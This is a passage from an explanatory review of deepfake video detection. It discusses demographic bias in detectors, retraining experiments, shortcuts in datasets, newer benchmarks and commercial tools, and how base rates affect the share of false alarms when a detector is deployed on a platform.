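Their own tests give this idea mixed support. They trained several detectors and tested them on photographs balanced by race and gender, along with fakes made by blending two faces of the same race and gender. When they trained Xception on FaceForensics++ alone, its error rate was 27.6% on Asian faces and 30.1% on Caucasian faces. Error rates differed by up to 10.7 points between groups and were highest for Caucasian women, the group that appears in the most real videos in that dataset. When they added a very large number of blended faces to the training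 data, Xception became much more accurate overall, but it wrongly flagged 22.4% of real photographs of Asian women as fake, compared with 6.8% of those of Caucasian men.

CapsuleForensics's developers trained it on FaceForensics++ without these extra blended faces. The closer comparison is therefore the first version of Xception, which had no particular trouble with Asian faces. The two studies used different detectors and test images, so this doesn't refute the 2021 result, but it leaves that result without an explanation or a close replication.

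Demographic gaps of some kind are still common in newer detectors. Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection*, compared ten existing detectors on AI-Face, a benchmark of over a million face images. For each detector, they calculated the largest difference between skin-tone groups in recall and in false-positive rate, and took the larger of the two as its gap. The gap was between 8 and 20 percentage points for the seven detectors not trained for fairness. A detector they trained to favor cues that work equally well for all groups had a gap of 0.7 points and a higher AUC than any of the ten. Its training and test images came from the same benchmark, so the gap may be wider on unfamiliar fakes.

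That method requires retraining the detector and using training images labeled by gender and skin tone. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection*, avoid both requirements by adding a small second network. It takes the detector's score and a numerical description of the face, and learns to correct the score for the kinds of faces the detector tends to score incorrectly. They compared 14 groups, defined by gender and ethnicity, on the OpenForensics dataset. For both detectors they tried, including a version of Xception, the lowest accuracy of any group was higher with this correction than with any other method they tested.

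## Retraining the detectors, later tests, and what deployment demands

After testing the detectors as released, Pu and colleagues checked whether extra training would improve them. They retrained CapsuleForensics and MesoNet, the two supervised detectors with the highest F1 scores on DF-W. Each time, they started from the developers' trained network and adjusted all its layers using one of two new sets of faces.

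### Two ways of retraining

In *domain adaptation*, the detector gets a few examples of the kind of video it will face. The team drew 50 fakes at random from DF-W, 40 from YouTube and 10 from Bilibili. They used so few because a defender would struggle to collect many deepfakes made for misuse. In each video, they found by hand a ten-second clip with only swapped faces, and sampled 100 faces from that clip. For real examples, they took 50 faces from each of 120 videos, spread evenly over the six research datasets.

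*Source expansion* uses only videos from the research datasets, with no internet deepfakes. The team took 240 fake and 240 real videos, again spread evenly over the datasets, and sampled 40 faces from each video. They hoped more varied training data would help the detector recognize unfamiliar fakes.

The table gives the F1 scores for CapsuleForensics, along with those of the detector that won Facebook's competition.

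| F1 score on | CapsuleForensics as released | After domain adaptation | After source expansion | Competition winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DF-W | 77% | 91% | 71% | 81% |
| DF-R | 66% | 65% | 93% | 89% |
| FaceForensics++ | 95% | 91% | 95% | 91% |
| UADFV | 67% | 90% | 96% | 95% |
| DFD | 77% | 81% | 95% | 92% |
| DFDC | 63% | 48% | 93% | 90% |
| Celeb-DF | 57% | 75% | 91% | 91% |
| DeepFakeTIMIT | 53% | 14% | 92% | 79% |

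Domain adaptation raised the score on DF-W by 14 points. The published precision and recall imply that the false-positive rate fell from about 39% to 14%. But the detector got worse on three of the six research datasets, and on DeepFakeTIMIT it nearly stopped working. Retraining only the top 30 of the network's 160 layers limited this damage. The score on DeepFakeTIMIT recovered to 52%, while the score on DF-W fell to 87%.

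Source expansion, by contrast, produced excellent scores on the research datasets but lowered the score on DF-W. Pu and colleagues concluded that simply combining academic datasets can't capture what internet deepfakes are like. That is a broad conclusion to draw from 480 training videos, and a much larger combination of datasets later did better.

MesoNet got worse on DF-W with both methods, falling from 74% to 62% after domain adaptation and to 67% after source expansion. The team suspected that the network was too small, with about 28,000 parameters compared with 3.9 million for CapsuleForensics. The retraining itself seems to have failed. After source expansion, MesoNet scored only 62% on the research datasets that had supplied its training examples, so we can learn little from its results about which method is better.

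### The competition winner

Facebook's competition ended in 2020 with more than 2,000 submissions. The winner, Selim Seferbekov, trained a detector on DFDC's public training set of about 119,000 clips. The detector averages the predictions of seven networks. Seferbekov hid parts of the faces during training, which discourages a network from relying on any single feature.

This detector scored 81% on DF-W, better than any of the seven off-the-shelf detectors. Its recall was 93%, but its precision was only 71%, so it wrongly flagged about 38% of the real videos. It scored higher on five of the six research datasets than on DF-W, including several that Seferbekov had not used for training. Most of the off-the-shelf detectors had done better on DF-W than on DF-R, but this detector did worse, as did CapsuleForensics after source expansion. Internet deepfakes may therefore have been a distinct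 problem after all, but one that appeared only in detectors that could already handle most researchers' fakes.

The Zao videos seem to have made detection harder. The winner scored 85% on the YouTube part of DF-W and 79% on the Bilibili part, where its best setting flagged about 42% of the real videos as fake.

### Does the 91% reflect better detection?

The retraining experiment has a flaw that could have inflated its main result. In both training and testing, the fakes came from YouTube and Bilibili, and the real videos came from research datasets. Any trait that distinguishes platform videos from research clips, such as the platform's compression or the lighting of a film scene, would have helped the detector get the right answer, so it may have partly learned to detect where a video came from. This is an inference from the experiment's design, and Pu and colleagues didn't test for it.

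The results on the research datasets are a partial check, because the real and fake videos in each dataset come from the same project and recognizing the platform can't help. On the pooled sample, the retrained detector was no better than the original (65% compared with 66%), which suggests that the gain on DF-W depended heavily on something specific to that test.

Results on the separate datasets were more encouraging. The detector's recall rose from 65% to 84% on Celeb-DF and from 57% to 86% on UADFV, and its false-positive rate fell on both. The retraining set had included real videos from these datasets but none of their fakes, so a detector that had learned only that research footage is real would have missed more of their fakes. The retrained detector had therefore probably learned something about swapped faces that carried over to these datasets.

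The strangest result was on DeepFakeTIMIT, where the retrained detector flagged about 12% of the fakes and 59% of the real videos, so some cue was misleading it. One guess is that the cue was sharpness. If the DF-W fakes looked sharper than the real research clips, the detector may have learned to treat sharp faces as suspicious, and it would then tend to miss the fakes in DeepFakeTIMIT, which are blurry.

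Domain adaptation probably improved detection, but by less than 14 points. A second problem also suggests a smaller gain. A few channels had posted most of the YouTube videos, so the 40 YouTube fakes used for retraining probably came largely from channels that also dominated the test set. The detector may have learned those creators' habits. Keeping each channel's videos entirely in either the training set or the test set would have prevented this overlap.

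Shortcuts of this kind do occur in deepfake datasets. Astrid and Foteinopoulou (2026), in *File Size as a Potential Dataset Bias in Audio-Visual Deepfake Data*, tried to tell real videos from fake ones using only file size divided by video length, treating larger values as more suspicious. This method had an AUC of 91% on the dataset of the 1M-Deepfakes Detection Challenge and 86% on FakeAVCeleb, another widely used dataset, but did no better than guessing on DFDC. The differences in file size may arise because researchers make the fakes from existing videos and then save them again with different settings.

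The shortcut also carried over between datasets. A simple model based on file size and video length, fitted to the first dataset, had an AUC of 85% on FakeAVCeleb. Good results on an unfamiliar dataset therefore don't prove that a detector has learned to recognize forgery. Astrid and Foteinopoulou didn't show that actual detectors use this shortcut. A detector given only cropped faces has no access to the file size, though differences in compression may leave traces in the picture. The two researchers recommend checking whether a detector's results hold up on real and fake videos matched for file properties.

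### Tests on newer videos

Deepfake-Eval-2024 largely avoids the source problem, because people had flagged both its real and fake videos as suspicious, mostly on the same platforms. Besides face swaps, it includes altered lip movements and wholly generated scenes. Chandra and colleagues tested three open-source video detectors on it, then retrained them on 60% of its videos and tested them on the rest.

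| Detector | AUC on its developers' test data | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | AUC after retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GenConViT | 96% | 63% | 82% | 75% |
| FTCN | 87% | 50% | 71% | 65% |
| Styleflow | 95% | 51% | 56% | 53% |

As released, two of the three detectors did no better than chance. The average fall in AUC, calculated from the table, was about 41%, not the 50% that Chandra and colleagues reported and others have repeated. Retraining greatly improved GenConViT and FTCN, which supports the idea behind domain adaptation. Even so, the retrained GenConViT caught only 65% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 17% of the real videos, well short of what CapsuleForensics had achieved on DF-W.

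The best of six commercial video detectors, in versions from December 2024, was 78% accurate, and the second best was 66% accurate. Chandra and colleagues estimate that human analysts would get at least 90% right, because their labelers disagreed on fewer than 10% of the items. But the labelers could look up the original footage and read fact-checkers' reports, whereas most detectors analyze only the file.

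The open-source detectors' accuracy was 31% lower on videos that mix real and fake faces, and still 17% lower after retraining. Such videos had also led Pu and colleagues to change the scoring rule in 2021. Retraining closed most of the gap for videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, the technology behind many text-to-video systems. Accuracy on these was 21% lower than on other videos before retraining and 5% lower after.

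In *Improving Generalization in Deepfake Detection with Face Foundation Models and Metric Learning*, Mylonas and Papadopoulos (2025) in effect tried source expansion on a far larger scale. They took a network pretrained on 3.3 million pictures of real faces and trained it on over 200,000 videos from five research datasets. It had an AUC of 93% on WildDeepfake, whose internet videos date from 2020 or earlier. A detector trained on combined research datasets can therefore work on internet deepfakes of about the same age, if there is enough data.

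The same detector had an AUC of 83% on a collection the team built over five years with professional fact-checkers, but only 57% on Deepfake-Eval-2024. Age is a likely reason for the decline, but the collections also differ in the kinds of forgery they contain, and the team used only 112 real videos from the newest one.

The two detector designs that Pu and colleagues retrained also performed poorly in a later test. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested ten detectors, including these two, on five-second clips made with newer methods, most of which animate a face instead of swapping it. CapsuleForensics had an average AUC of 67% and MesoNet 50%, while the best detector reached 72%. Human viewers reached 93%, but this figure comes from averaging many people's ratings of each clip, so a single viewer would probably do worse.

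Political deepfakes are a harder test because they include the videos people most want to check. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested detectors on 173 political videos that had circulated on social media. The best academic or government detector had an AUC of 74%, and three commercial tools ranged from 45% to 78%. About 82% of the videos were fake, so labeling every video fake would have been more accurate than any of the three commercial tools.

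OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5 had the highest AUC, at 85%. Lin and colleagues suggest that such paid models benefit from looking up information online. GPT-5 may therefore have recognized some well-known incidents without detecting any flaw in the picture. That advantage would disappear if the fake were new or showed a private person.

Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, evaluated the April 2026 version of the detector sold by their own company, BitMind. The company runs a continuous contest in which some participants submit new fakes and others submit detectors, and it builds its product from the winning entries. On 814 videos from Deepfake-Eval-2024, the detector had an AUC of 82%, about the same as the retrained GenConViT, though it had not been trained on that collection. At its standard cutoff, it caught 58% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 14%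 of the real videos. At a cutoff strict enough to flag only 1% of the real videos, it caught 24% of the fakes.

BitMind's separate model for videos of faces had AUCs of 95% on DFDC and nearly 100% on Celeb-DF. High scores on those older datasets evidently don't reliably predict performance on the videos people share.

Miyachi and Uys also measured how much updates improved the detector, using a fixed set of videos from recent generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. The AUC rose from 86% for the November 2025 version to 90% in January and 94% in April. The later versions had trained on other videos from the same generators, so the increase shows how fast the company adapted to those generators but doesn't measure how well the detector handles one absent from its training data.

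### How many alarms would be false

All of these tests used collections in which a large share of the videos were fake. On a platform, nearly all uploads are real, so precision would be far lower. If $b$ is the base rate, $R$ the recall and $F$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{bR}{bR + (1-b)F}.$$

Suppose a platform checks 10,000 videos, of which 100 are fake. The table applies each detector's measured rates to them.

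| Detector | Fakes caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900 real videos) | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CapsuleForensics as released | 86 | about 3,800 | 2% |
| Competition winner | 93 | about 3,800 | 2% |
| CapsuleForensics after domain adaptation | 94 | about 1,400 | 6% |
| GenConViT retrained on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | 65 | about 1,700 | 4% |
| BitMind, standard cutoff | 58 | about 1,400 | 4% |
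| BitMind, strict cutoff | 24 | about 100 | 19% |

The 1% base rate is invented, and the true rate on a large platform could be much lower. The calculation also assumes that each detector would do as well on ordinary uploads as it did in its test. That is doubtful for the three rows from the 2021 study, because its real videos came from research datasets and the team picked the share of frames that gave the best F1 score. The last three rows come from harder videos, so the table can't be used to rank the detectors.

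At this base rate, a detector that catches 94% of fakes would need a false-positive rate of about 0.95% for half of its alarms to be correct. The retrained CapsuleForensics had a false-positive rate of 14%.

The same detectors are more useful where people have already picked out suspicious videos. Nearly half of the videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024 are fake, and the retrained GenConViT had a precision of 78% on that dataset. A fact-checker might find that helpful as one clue among several, but a platform couldn't use such a detector to remove videos automatically.

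### What a test before deployment should include

A platform considering a detector should test it on recent videos from its own site, both real and fake. The real videos should be chosen as carefully as the fakes and include long videos, crowded scenes and heavily compressed footage. The test should also count videos the detector can't process. Chandra and colleagues left these out of their scores, which is reasonable when comparing detectors, but a platform still has to decide what to do with them.

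The tester should fix the cutoff, and any rule for combining frames, before seeing the test results. A detector with a high AUC can still have a poor cutoff. Of the three commercial video tools Lin and colleagues tested, Hive Moderation had the highest AUC (78%) but the lowest accuracy (45%). In principle a user could choose a better cutoff, but as Lin and colleagues point out, users rarely have enough videos of known origin to do so, and a cutoff that works now may fail on newer fakes.

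Recall at a low false-positive rate, such as 1%, is the most useful single figure for screening uploads. Measuring it reliably takes many real videos. The BitMind test had 429, so its 1% cutoff depended on about four of them, and a slightly different sample could have given a noticeably different recall. With 10,000 real videos, about 100 would be false alarms, enough for a fairly stable estimate.

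The tester should also report missed fakes and false alarms separately for different groups of people. CapsuleForensics did about as well as chance on Asian faces in 2021, which was not apparent from its overall score. If a detector wrongly flags one group's videos more often, that group will have more of its genuine videos removed or questioned. This check requires a lot of data because each group needs its own large sample of real videos.

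Finally, the platform has to repeat the test when new tools appear. Testing once a year may be too slow, since a new tool can become popular within a month, as Zao did.
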